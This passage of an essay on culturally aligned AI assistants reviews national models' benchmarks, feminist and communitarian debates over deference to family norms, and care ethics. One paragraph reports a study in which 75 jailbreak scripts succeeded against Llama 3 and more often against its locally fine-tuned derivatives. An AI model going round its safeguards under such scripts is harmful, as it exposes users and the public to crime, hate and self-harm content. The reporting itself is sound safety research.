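| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

Among these home models, only the Chinese one beat GPT-4o. GPT-4o is probably much larger than Typhoon or Nordic-Llama3, so part of the gap reflects money rather than nationality. The small Llama 3 in the last column is a fairer comparison, because Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 were both built from it. Both scored slightly lower than it did, by the equivalent of three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian, so local training seems to have added nothing measurable on these exams. (Nordic-Llama3 comes from Sweden, so Norwegian was not quite its home language.) The Korean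 result is stronger evidence for national models, since HyperClovaX scored about 15 points higher in Korean than the large French and Chinese models.

A model could answer questions about Joseon dynasty holidays correctly and still give advice that Koreans would find bizarre. Chae and colleagues therefore also asked 15 native speakers to rate longer answers about etiquette and taboos, without telling them which model had written each one. In Thai, Typhoon scored 3.0 out of 5 for fluency and Llama 3 scored only 1.0. For fit with Thai culture, however, Typhoon scored 3.0 and Llama 3 scored 3.5. With so few raters, the half-point difference means little, but local training had clearly improved the Thai more than the cultural fit. HyperClovaX scored highest of all ten models on cultural fit when asked to continue a Korean novel.

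The safety results were worse. Chae and colleagues combined each of ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, with 75 scripts designed to get round a model's rules. The attacks succeeded in 15.6% of attempts against Llama 3, and two to three times as often against Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3. The extra training had presumably undone some of Llama's safety training. A community that wants a model to reflect its views on marriage has no reason to want weaker safeguards.

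These models are old by now, but the best American ones still have an advantage in knowledge. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a November benchmark of regional knowledge in many languages, found that all four frontier models it tested beat every model with downloadable weights, the best of which was 12.4 points behind the leader. Developers who build on downloadable models therefore start at a disadvantage. But every model did worse on knowledge found mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts, by about 14 points on average, and a community's own texts could help most there. Users can also help themselves a little by asking in the local language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and found that nearly all of them had better access to local knowledge in that language, after allowing for their better English.

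A country with its own model may still prefer a foreign one for some purposes. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile's government to support the use of AI in public administration. Lu and colleagues expect governments to combine national and commercial models like this. A Chilean who deals with a ministry may therefore still get an assistant whose defaults a Californian company chose.

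### Does a foreign base keep its defaults?

A model's knowledge of Indian customs is different from its agreement with Indian values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for India and six general ones on both. On ten World Values Survey questions, Americans' average answers were closer to Indians' than those any model built for India gave when the instructions named no country. On 94 other survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ, the Indian model Sarvam-M leaned towards American opinion, and did so more than Mistral 3.1, the French model it is based on. None of the models leaned towards Indian opinion by a statistically significant margin.

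Agarwal and colleagues could compare four of the Indian models with the foreign models they were built on, and three of the four did worse than the originals on knowledge of Indian customs. In a writing experiment with 115 Indians, suggestions from Sarvam-M made the texts more Western or more exotic, much as GPT-4o's did. They blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in the first stage of training.

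Matching Indian opinion more closely could require a developer to make a model more favourable to military rule. When pollsters asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98% on "very bad". Agarwal and colleagues count this as a failure to reflect the Indian public, and statistically it is one. But correcting it would move the model away from the views of the many Indians who oppose military rule and are also part of the community.

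Training a model from scratch would not necessarily remove foreign defaults. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) summarises research on what it calls a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit signs of culture become much rarer in the later stages of training and data from a few places dominates. A team could train a model on Arabic books, then teach it to give advice using borrowed examples that always end with a reminder to set boundaries.

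Developers can shift a model's defaults by choosing its training text with that aim. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V2 filtered out training text that reflected specifically American views, and the model then did worse on tests of agreement with American values. But removing American views does not add Chinese ones. In Europe, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that by one of its measures European models expressed the most support for most of the values in Germany's constitution, followed by American and then Chinese models. However, no model was consistently hostile to those values, and support for human dignity or freedom is weak evidence of whether a model has a German view of old age or Sunday shopping.

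### Whose values go in?

Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to find out what a culturally faithful model would have to reflect. Differences between groups within a country, such as old and young or women and men, were nearly as large as the differences between countries, and sometimes larger. All four countries are in Asia, so including a country such as Brazil might have made nationality look more important. Still, a developer who consults only young people in Seoul will not get a model that represents South Koreans as a whole.

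Participants described their own values and the values they thought their community expected, which differed. When language models simulated community members, their answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to participants' own values. They were also closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older people. An assistant built on such simulations could present a belief as universal in a community when many members privately doubt it.

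The study also suggests that a local model would not necessarily be less individualistic. Participants ranked the values behind their answers to particular questions. Conformity outweighed self-direction on law and rights, but on personal life choices self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity, averaged over the four countries. A model that reflected these participants' values might therefore tell a user in Osaka to choose her own career, and that advice would not make the model any more foreign.

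Surveys give every member's opinion equal weight, but many communities do not. The Catholic Church has a recognised procedure for settling what it teaches, so the makers of Magisterium AI can choose its texts without polling Catholics. Sunni Islam has several schools of law and no central authority to choose between them. Muslims in northern Nigeria mostly follow the Maliki school, and a chatbot with a library of Hanafi rulings from Pakistan could give the widow in Kano an answer that is sound Islamic law but not the law her family follows. The person who chose that library might have been a scholar, or a programmer who used the texts that were easiest to download.

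### Dissenters and official answers

A Catholic who disagrees with Magisterium AI can use ChatGPT instead, and liberals have little reason to object to Magisterium AI, since Rawls never asked churches to be neutral. But taxpayers of every faith fund a government's assistant, and a pensioner may have to use it to claim a pension. The liberal argument for neutrality therefore applies in full to a national assistant, though it applied only weakly to a private company's chatbot. The more closely a national model follows one conception of the good, the harder it is to justify to citizens who reject that conception, including women who think the community's spokesmen have ignored them.

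Since 2023, Chinese law has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that incites people to subvert state power. An approved assistant is unlikely to give a Beijing student the same account of the 1989 killings as a bereaved mother in the same city would. Officials can describe such rules in communitarian terms, as a defence of shared values against foreign influence. But Sandel does not think a value is right just because it prevails in a community, and MacIntyre describes a tradition as an argument, which its members can't continue if one side is silenced. Whether dissenters may publish a rival model would be a better test of the communitarian claim than whether the official model quotes the classics.

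Rules like these may also affect models built in other countries on the same base model. Alibaba has to obey Chinese law, and a Southeast Asian model built on its Qwen model could inherit answers shaped by that law, for example when a Filipino fisherman asks who owns a reef in the South China Sea. Developers can train such answers out, but only if they look for them first.

### MacIntyre and the telephone company

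People who promote national models often promise more than better performance in Thai or Korean. Chae and colleagues quote Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that countries use to train such models. Huang said in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

MacIntyre distrusted this kind of language from governments. In a passage reprinted in First Things' *States and Phone Companies*, he described the modern state as a supplier of services that never gives value for money, and also as a "repository of sacred values" that sometimes invites citizens to die for it. He compared this to "being asked to die for the telephone company".

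In *MacIntyre against the modern state*, Aksiuto (2020) explains MacIntyre's distinction between public goods and a common good. Everyone needs public goods such as roads and police, whatever they think about how to live, and MacIntyre agreed that states should provide some of them. A common good is one that people come to share, as in a string quartet. The players may join with their own ambitions, but in time each comes to want the quartet to play well, and that becomes part of what is good for each of them. MacIntyre thought a political community needed a shared good of this sort, which its members would work out by arguing together. He found examples in parishes, villages and hospitals. A state with millions of citizens is too large for that kind of argument, and he thought wealthy elites controlled most of what passes for it. When a state claims to be the guardian of a common good, he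 expected the result to be "either ludicrous or disastrous or both".

By this standard a national model is a public good. An assistant that speaks good Khmer is worth having for the same reasons as a road, and a government can build one without claiming that it embodies Cambodian identity. If a ministry does make that claim, it is using the language of community to describe something the community did not make. Latam-GPT is even further from MacIntyre's standard because it serves a region of hundreds of millions of people, from Mapuche farmers in southern Chile to bankers in Mexico City.

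Aksiuto thinks MacIntyre's standard is too strict. He sees no reason why a whole country could not deliberate well enough, if the media covered the debate fairly and the various groups in society had their say. If a country argued in public for a year about how its assistant should discuss inheritance, and then changed the assistant as a result, it would be odd to say that its citizens had only borrowed the language of community. Apertus's developers made such a debate easier by publishing their training data, but people still have to hold it.

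A smaller group could meet MacIntyre's standard with much less equipment. The doctors, nurses and chaplains of a Catholic hospital might spend months arguing with patients' families about when to stop tube feeding, write down what they agreed and why, and give the document to an assistant to search. The model behind the assistant would still be foreign, and its answers might still begin with what the family wants. But a nurse who saw it misstate the agreement could raise the mistake at the next meeting, where the people who wrote the document could correct it.

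## Should an assistant defer to a culture whose norms subordinate women?

Patients' families would help write the Catholic hospital's agreement, so it could reasonably be said to represent them. But the people who set a community's rules about marriage are often men, or older women who were newly married decades ago. Suppose a newly married accountant in Jaipur asks an assistant whether to leave her job because her in-laws expect it. It would be hard for the assistant to open its reply in a way that satisfied both a communitarian and a feminist. The communitarian might want it to treat the in-laws' expectation as a possible duty, and would object if it began with her career goals. The feminist might want it to ask why nobody expects her husband to resign.

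### Whose tradition?

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem for MacIntyre in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She pointed out that he writes about "men and women" when discussing traditions whose founders had only men in mind. Aristotle thought women's reason lacked authority, and the life of politics and philosophy he recommended to free men depended on women and slaves doing the housework. Writing "he or she" hides this dependence, and a woman looking to that tradition for guidance on how to live would find that it mostly discusses women as wives.

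MacIntyre can answer that people correct their own traditions, as modern Aristotelians did by dropping Aristotle's views on women. But he describes a tradition as an argument carried on over generations, and for most of those generations men kept women out of it. Feminism also fits his description. Feminists have argued with one another for more than two centuries, by standards they worked out along the way, so he can't dismiss their objections as coming from outside all traditions.

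Okin's 1997 essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" shifted the dispute from philosophers to present-day minority cultures. Some liberals wanted governments to give these cultures special rights, such as subsidies or exemptions from general laws, because people need a secure culture in order to choose how to live. Okin replied in a longer version, *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), that cultures devote much of their regulation to marriage, children and inheritance, so protecting "cultural practices" affects women more than men. She also argued that a girl's self-respect depends at least as much on her place within her culture as on whether the culture survives. She cited a study of a Californian high school in which immigrant boys tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while families expected girls to carry on the old one through their marriages and children.

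Okin's most provocative claim was that women in a patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture were "gradually to become extinct" or, preferably, to change. In *Susan Okin Responds*, her later reply to critics, she denied wanting to eliminate any culture and said she opposed only special rights to guarantee a culture's continuation. Anne Phillips records in *Multiculturalism without Culture* that Okin came to regret the essay's title. Phillips shared some of Okin's concern and thought that fear of cultural imperialism was making it hard for feminists to call any practice oppressive.

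The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agreed with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict but gave priority to tolerating minorities. He had argued earlier that the wider society should leave a group alone if its members are prepared to acquiesce in its way of life. Okin objected that people may acquiesce because they have no power, or because they learned as children that they were inferior. An assistant that went along with family rules whenever the user didn't complain would be applying Kukathas's standard.

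### Protecting a group, restricting its members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka offered a way to support minority cultures without abandoning the women in them. He distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which stop members from questioning or giving up the group's customs. Reserving land for an indigenous people is an external protection, while punishing a member who converts to another religion is an internal restriction. Kymlicka generally supports external protections and opposes internal restrictions. By this test, people in Jaipur could reasonably want an assistant that doesn't assume Californian family life, but not one that tells wives to obey their husbands.

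One measure can both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its members. If a tribe holds its land in common, outsiders can't buy it up piece by piece, but members can't use it as collateral for a loan. Kymlicka calls the restriction on members a by-product. Halley replies in *Culture Constrains* that most members would typically have no property they could sell. Okin worried instead that the distinction between protection and restriction misses what happens at home. Even without a rule against working wives, the accountant's in-laws could pressure her by refusing to speak to her at dinner. Okin thought that virtually no culture, majority or minority, would pass a test for sex discrimination inside the household. Kymlicka shared this concern, but it makes his distinction less useful for judging families than for judging laws.

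In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar proposed dividing authority within a single dispute so that women would not have to choose between their culture and their rights. In a divorce, for example, the religious group would decide whether the couple are still married in the eyes of their community, and the state would decide who gets the house. If the group offered a woman no remedy, she could take her case to the state at points fixed in advance, which would give religious leaders a reason to reform their rules before members left.

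A well-known Indian case shows what Shachar's plan could change. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk by Okin that reused the essay's title, describes a Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after about 40 years. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims protested that the court had no right to interpret their law, and in 1986 parliament passed an act that, as Okin reads it, removed the claim to support. Under Shachar's plan, Muslim authorities would have decided whether the marriage was over, and a civil court would have decided whether he had to pay support.

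The questions of a wife's marital status and what she receives in a divorce can be hard to keep apart. In Israel, a Jewish wife can't remarry until her husband grants a religious divorce, and Okin notes that some husbands demand money for it. A husband can thus use his control over her status to get her to give up what a civil court awards her.

Shachar's idea is easier to apply to an assistant, because nobody has to rewrite family law. A temple or mosque could decide how its chatbot explains the duties of marriage, while the company supplying the model could require the chatbot to tell users, when relevant, about the civil law on money and violence. OpenAI's ranking of instructions already allows such a requirement, since OpenAI's rules outrank those of the organisation that deploys the model.

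### Who gets to describe the culture?

The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, warned in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997) against picturing cultures as sealed packages, each with its own values. In her family, women studied longer and married later with each generation, and relatives did not consider this a betrayal of Indian culture. But when she criticised how families treated women, they called it Westernization. Narayan traces her feminism to her mother's misery under a harsh mother-in-law, which she knew about long before she read feminist theory. So both people who defend a culture's treatment of women and foreigners who condemn the whole culture for it may be mistaking one side's description of the culture for the culture itself.

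Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, makes a similar complaint about Okin, noting that liberal values are not so foreign to many formerly colonised peoples. He also says her proposal to consult young women in particular recalls "divide and rule". Okin answers that an older woman's standing often depends on having raised her children and grandchildren to follow the rules, which gives her a reason to enforce them. Young women also disagree among themselves, as in the French dispute over headscarves that Okin mentions, where some saw the scarf as a statement of identity and others as something their families imposed.

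If Narayan is right, an assistant that tells the accountant "in your culture, wives usually put the family first" sides with the in-laws on a question that Indians themselves dispute.

### Are less Western models worse for women?

Researchers have begun to test whether making a model less Western makes it less respectful of rights. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five models the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers with those of people in dozens of countries. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of one of three regional charters.

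Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models' answers were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that violated at least one article, with the most Western model first.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
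| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The 2% to 4% figure seems to be the percentage-point gap between GPT-4 and the two least Western models, Qwen and BLOOM, under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five, did about as badly as Qwen there and worst under the Southeast Asian charter. BLOOM, the least Western, came second best under the Arab charter. These results seem better explained by GPT-4 being a better model than by a trade-off between cultural diversity and rights.

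The published examples about gender don't fit the trade-off well either. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, that men should be the ones to provide for the family, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. BLOOM agreed with the first statement and with the claim that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man".

These percentages come from models choosing options in a questionnaire, so they don't measure how often a model gives harmful advice. Some of the supposed violations are also opinions about facts. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that governments prevent opposition candidates from running "fairly often", the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, though a human rights campaigner might give the same answer. On a sample of 150 answers, the judges agreed with the researchers' final verdicts 91% of the time,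 which makes gaps of two to four points hard to interpret. Three of the five models also served as the judges, and all five are now several generations old.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked 11 models to judge particular situations. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. The limits were mild or severe, and the government imposed them in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. In one scenario, officials make hurricane survivors in public shelters wear electronic tracking wristbands. Samway and colleagues also translated the scenarios into seven other languages. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' replies from 1 (strongly rejecting the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

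The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. Most also accepted more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5 scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Instructions strongly affected some models. Gemma 3 endorsed nearly everything when told to defend government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 under the same instruction. A low score isn't always right, since some restrictions after a hurricane are sensible. Four graduate students who rated 20 of the scenarios had average scores ranging from 2.10 to 3.60.

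If the language effect extended to families, the accountant might get a more deferential answer in Hindi than in English. The study can't show this, because the government imposes the limit in every scenario and the researchers left out the article on discrimination. Okin had found a similar gap in the Universal Declaration itself. She said it protects people mainly against states, whereas the men who attack women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers. A better test of deference to families would have a relative, such as a mother-in-law, impose the limit instead of the government.

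### A fixed floor with pluralism above it

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should settle some standards in advance. Hundreds of millions of people hold values that AI companies publicly reject, such as the belief that a husband may sometimes beat his wife. Where a local majority holds such a view, an assistant must either defer to it or overrule it, and Kazeev and Phan want assistants to overrule it openly.

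One proposal sets a floor of four requirements: an assistant should be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, it should adapt its language and manners to the user, and also its recommendations where reasonable values conflict. The proposal treats career advice that assumes individualism as incompetent when the user comes from a collectivist culture. The assistant shouldn't adapt to values that violate the floor.

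Critics could object that the floor is itself a Western moral view. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that each requirement has a benchmark outside public opinion. For accuracy, the benchmark is reality. Gender roles, they say, have no such benchmark.

That reply causes trouble for their proposal. The advice "leave your job, because this family expects wives to stay at home" could be accurate about the family, honest and lawful. It could even be competent if the accountant's goal is to please her in-laws. Kazeev and Phan say they object to assistants that reproduce a population's misogyny, but none of their four requirements clearly rules this advice out. They would need to add equality between the sexes, which is the kind of moral claim they hoped to keep out of the floor.

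Developers could take that claim from human rights law. The Universal Declaration gives men and women equal rights in marriage and everyone the free choice of employment, but governments have disputed the details. Okin reported in 2001 that countries including India, Israel and Jordan had refused to fully accept an article on equality in marriage in the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women. The United States has never ratified the convention. According to Okin, countries made no such cultural exceptions to the convention on racial discrimination, which suggests that they were more willing to compromise on women's equality. A government's objection also doesn't show that its female citizens object. Okin took the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing, attended by thousands of activists from poorer countries, as evidence that many of these women wanted an end to cultural excuses.

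A liberal can defend such a floor as a principle of right, about which an authority need not be neutral. But it matters how much the floor requires. In *Justice & Gender*, Okin argues that Rawls's theory could include women only if it applied its principles directly inside families and counted only non-sexist conceptions of the good as reasonable. That would exclude many religious views of marriage that Rawls was willing to tolerate. A lower floor would protect a woman's safety, her equal standing and her freedom to refuse, while leaving a couple free to divide work along traditional lines. It is easier to defend to people who disagree about marriage, though Okin would say it permits too much.

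### Four answers for the accountant

An assistant that followed the local majority would have to choose which of its opinions to follow. In a Pew survey of about 30,000 Indians in 2019 and 2020, 54% said that men and women should both be responsible for earning money, but 87% agreed that a wife must always obey her husband. If a woman's in-laws want her to quit her job, the first result supports keeping it, while the second supports quitting if her husband sides with his parents. The majority in her in-laws' neighbourhood may disagree with both of these national majorities.

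The rights floor would stop the assistant from telling a woman that she must obey because she is a woman. It wouldn't settle whether she should give up her work, since the freedom to choose one's work includes the freedom to give it up. If the assistant went no further, it would tell her only that the decision was hers, which she may already know, and a communitarian would recognise the familiar reminder about personal choice.

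An assistant could help her more by describing the disagreement within her own culture. Savitribai Phule, who began teaching girls in Pune in 1848, belongs to Indian tradition as much as the in-laws' expectation does. There may also be a daughter-in-law elsewhere in the family who works. These examples could help her when she talks to her family, where a quotation from the Universal Declaration might not. But an assistant that mentioned only reformers would be arguing for one side while appearing only to describe her culture. It should also give the in-laws' best reasons, such as a sick grandmother who needs care, and say when it doesn't know what is usual in her community.

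Asking the woman what she wants respects her and avoids assuming that she agrees with either the majority or the reformers. But as Sandel would point out, it can also turn a question about duty into one about preference. Her preferences may also reflect what others have always expected of her. In the audit of ten dilemmas, models' advice was most individualist on women's careers, so an assistant may already be inclined to interpret whatever she says as a wish to keep her job.

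The assistant could combine these policies by using the floor to limit what it says, drawing the reasons on each side from the disagreement among Indians, and asking about her situation. It might ask whether the family needs care or simply dislikes working wives, whether her husband would share that care, and whether she could return to work later. It should also raise a point Okin took from the economist Albert Hirschman, that whoever can leave a relationship more easily has more say within it. If the accountant gives up her salary, she may lose influence over later decisions, including whether she goes back to work. A traditional father who wanted his daughter safe might tell her the same thing and suggest that she keep some money in her own name.

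## What do care ethicists find wrong with impartial advice?

Care ethics is the moral theory that starts from dependence, attention and responsibility in particular relationships. Its supporters doubt that a detached, impartial adviser can give good advice about such relationships. If the accountant in Jaipur keeps her job, for example, somebody else may have to look after a sick grandmother. An adviser could weigh the accountant's interests fairly against her in-laws' without asking who that would be.

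### Jake, Amy and Heinz

The psychologist Carol Gilligan began this line of criticism with *In a Different Voice* (1982). Her mentor at Harvard, Lawrence Kohlberg, had ranked moral reasoning in six stages, with universal principles of justice at the top. His interviewers asked children whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his wife will die without. The druggist wants $2,000, but Heinz can raise only half, and the druggist will neither lower the price nor wait for the rest.

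*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprint of the second chapter of *In a Different Voice*, compares how two eleven-year-olds from the same class answered whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife's life. Jake said he should, because a life is worth more than money and the druggist can get his thousand dollars from someone else later. He called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die. She said that if he went to jail, his wife might get sick again and he couldn't get her more of the drug, so they should talk it out and find another way.

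The interviewer kept repeating the question, and Amy became less sure of herself. She scored a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argues that the interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed that he must and was considering how.

Amy did change the story, since the druggist had already refused, but people who want advice rarely have every other option ruled out. Suppose a woman looks after her husband, who has dementia, and asks an assistant whether to move him into a nursing home. An adviser who thought like Jake would compare the move with caring for him at home. One who thought like Amy would ask why she was considering it now. If he gets up four times a night and she hasn't slept properly since March, she may need someone to sit with him two nights a week more than she needs to decide about a nursing home.

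### Is it a woman's voice?

Many readers took Gilligan to mean that women reason like Amy and men like Jake. She wrote that she had chosen Amy to show a problem of interpretation rather than "to exemplify sex differences per se". However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* notes that she never fully stopped associating women with relational ethics. Critics said her samples were too narrow, since they included students at elite colleges and women considering abortions.

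In *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, Jaffee and Hyde pooled the research on this question and found that women used care reasoning more than men did, by 0.28 standard deviations, while men used justice reasoning more, by 0.19. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) pooled 19 studies of a related trait and found a similar gap of 0.25 in favour of women. An assistant that guessed someone's moral outlook from such differences would often be wrong.

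According to the New Statesman (2023), Gilligan now calls the "feminine" label a problem and describes care ethics as a human voice. The theory doesn't depend on a gender difference. If Amy noticed something that Kohlberg's scale missed, it would matter just as much coming from a boy. Walker and Snarey, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that the answer to the dilemma shifts if Heinz is Black, because Black men in the United States are more likely to face arrest and severe penalties. Amy's worry about jail then seems the more realistic answer.

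### Starting from dependence

Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, described caring in 1984 as a relationship between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The carer tries to receive the other person on that person's own terms, which Noddings called engrossment. In a reading in *Feminist Ethics*, she describes this as "feeling with" the other. She rejected universal principles as guides to action because what a person needs depends on the particular case. Music can calm patients with dementia, for example, but if a patient is a retired piano tuner, only someone who knows him would realise that the badly tuned piano in the home's day room would torment him.

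Held (2006), in *The Ethics of Care*, starts from the fact that everyone begins life dependent and most people become dependent again through illness or old age. Many obligations to dependent people are unchosen. A child doesn't pick her parents but may still owe them care. Held cites Sandel's criticism of liberalism with approval and agrees that relationships partly make people who they are. She adds that feminists have a lot of experience rejecting oppressive ties, a subject communitarians have tended to discuss less.

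Eva Feder Kittay, who developed her theory from the care of seriously disabled people, objects to picturing society as a group of free and equal individuals because this leaves out dependent people and the "dependency workers" who look after them. She proposed adding a principle to Rawls's theory of justice under which people would give care according to their capacity and receive it according to their need, with public support for carers. On this view, the woman's exhaustion is partly a question of justice, and an assistant that treated it only as a problem in her marriage would miss that.

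### How far does the criticism of impartiality go?

Some care ethicists think impartiality is the wrong ideal. Held writes that a child's claim on a parent can be compelling regardless of what universal principles require. The liberal philosopher Brian Barry argued that impartial rules can themselves permit partiality, for example when people choose holiday gifts for their friends. By the same reasoning, the woman may put her husband first because everyone could accept a rule that lets spouses do so. Held replies that the claims of particular people may be valid even when they conflict with the demand for universal rules.

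That reply can disadvantage strangers. Suppose the nursing home has one free bed, and the woman asks the assistant to help her exaggerate her husband's symptoms on the form. Another applicant may need the bed more. An assistant that considered only the people it was helping would have little reason to refuse.

A more moderate claim is that impartiality is incomplete. This is closer to Held's own view. She gives justice priority in law and care priority among family and friends, but thinks neither should be absent from the other's domain. Diemut Bubeck, whom she discusses, argues that questions of fairness arise within care. A father with two sick children, for example, has to decide how to divide his time between them.

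One can also argue that impartiality suits officials but not advisers. The manager of the nursing home has to choose between applicants, so she should treat them alike and hand the file to a colleague if one is her uncle. The woman's adviser isn't choosing between applicants and would give better advice if they knew her husband well. Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant therefore works better for a question about abortion law than for one about a husband with dementia.

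This last claim applies most directly to assistants, but it has to be combined with the moderate one. The husband's daughter from his first marriage may be asking the same assistant whether her stepmother wants him out of the house. Each woman needs the assistant to pay close attention to her own situation and to be fair to the other, who isn't there to speak. The assistant can do both without accepting the radical claim.

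A liberal could accept most of it too, since paying attention to someone's circumstances doesn't favour a conception of the good. But a liberal would disagree if the assistant treated the husband's need as a claim on his wife, regardless of what she wanted. Someone who regards marriage as an agreement that either person may end would reject that premise. An assistant built on care ethicists' commitments would therefore not be neutral either.

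### Tronto's phases in one conversation

The political theorist Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care broadly, as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Critics complain that this covers nearly every human activity. Tronto also offers a more exact account, which divides care into phases and names four qualities it requires, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. These qualities can serve as a checklist for the conversation about the nursing home.

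| Phase | Quality | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Did the assistant notice her lack of sleep, though she asked only about homes? |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Did it help her work out who should do what, or assume that she would do everything? |
| Care-giving | Competence | Was its information about night carers and funding correct for where she lives? |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Did it find out whether its suggestions helped her, and how her husband reacted? |

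A balanced list of pros and cons could do well on competence and fail the other three checks. The last check is the hardest to pass because most conversations end once the assistant has given its advice. The assistant also knows the husband only through what his wife says, and she is tired and may be angry with him.

### What designers have borrowed

Dignum's *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made an early case for basing AI on relational thinking, including feminist philosophy and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Google DeepMind's report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) listed care among the values of appropriate relationships, along with benefit, human flourishing and autonomy. Drawing on Tronto and Noddings, it argued that carers have power over the people they care for, so they must be attentive and responsible and must understand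 the details of each situation. It applied this particularly to developers' relationships with their users.

Gabriel and colleagues then made a very liberal choice. They set out only minimal conditions for a good relationship with an assistant and left users to explore the rest, because users may reasonably disagree about what such a relationship would be. This treats care more as a limit on what developers may do to users than as an aim for the advice itself.

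Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, went further and asked how chatbots affect the relationships through which people cope with distress. Between April and July 2026 they interviewed 17 people aged 20 to 25 in the United States with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety and depression. Participants each chose two of four situations: telling someone close about their distress, handling a conflict, learning to cope better, and getting professional help. They then arranged cards on an online board to show what a chatbot should do and what other people should do.

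The researchers identified eight roles for a chatbot, two for each situation. It could prepare people for a difficult conversation and supply words or evidence for it. In a conflict, it could let the user vent their initial anger and help structure a message. It could set up exercises for learning to cope and step away as the user improved. It could also help patients take a more active part in their treatment and find a professional. Most of these roles resemble Amy's answer because they help the user deal with another person.

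But the scenarios pushed participants in this direction. In the one about conflict, for instance, the user turned to the chatbot "not to take your side". The study therefore can't show how many young people would want such a chatbot if nobody had suggested it, and it did not measure whether one would help. Liu and Ishfaq also list one man as a non-user of AI but quote him describing what he asked it, so it isn't always clear whether participants were describing real or imagined use.

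Participants' accounts of their own use are more informative. One man asked a chatbot to assess an argument and apologised after it told him he was in the wrong. At other times it agreed with him, which made him more confident, and he told the other person that they could ask the chatbot. A woman used a chatbot to research her medication and later stopped taking it, and her doctor did not know she had used a chatbot for the research. Another woman had to tell the chatbot in advance which suggestions would upset her. As Liu and Ishfaq point out, people need to understand their own emotions fairly well to get good support this way, and those who most need support may find that hardest.

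Some participants wanted more fairness from the chatbot. One asked it not to make the other person in a conflict seem like a villain, which is what one would ask of a good judge. This suggests that impartiality is an incomplete ideal rather than the wrong one. A chatbot that just agrees with its user is partial without being caring. Liu and Ishfaq recommend that the chatbot separate accepting a feeling from endorsing an interpretation. It could accept that the woman feels abandoned by her stepdaughter without agreeing that the stepdaughter is selfish.

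### Strangers and unpaid work

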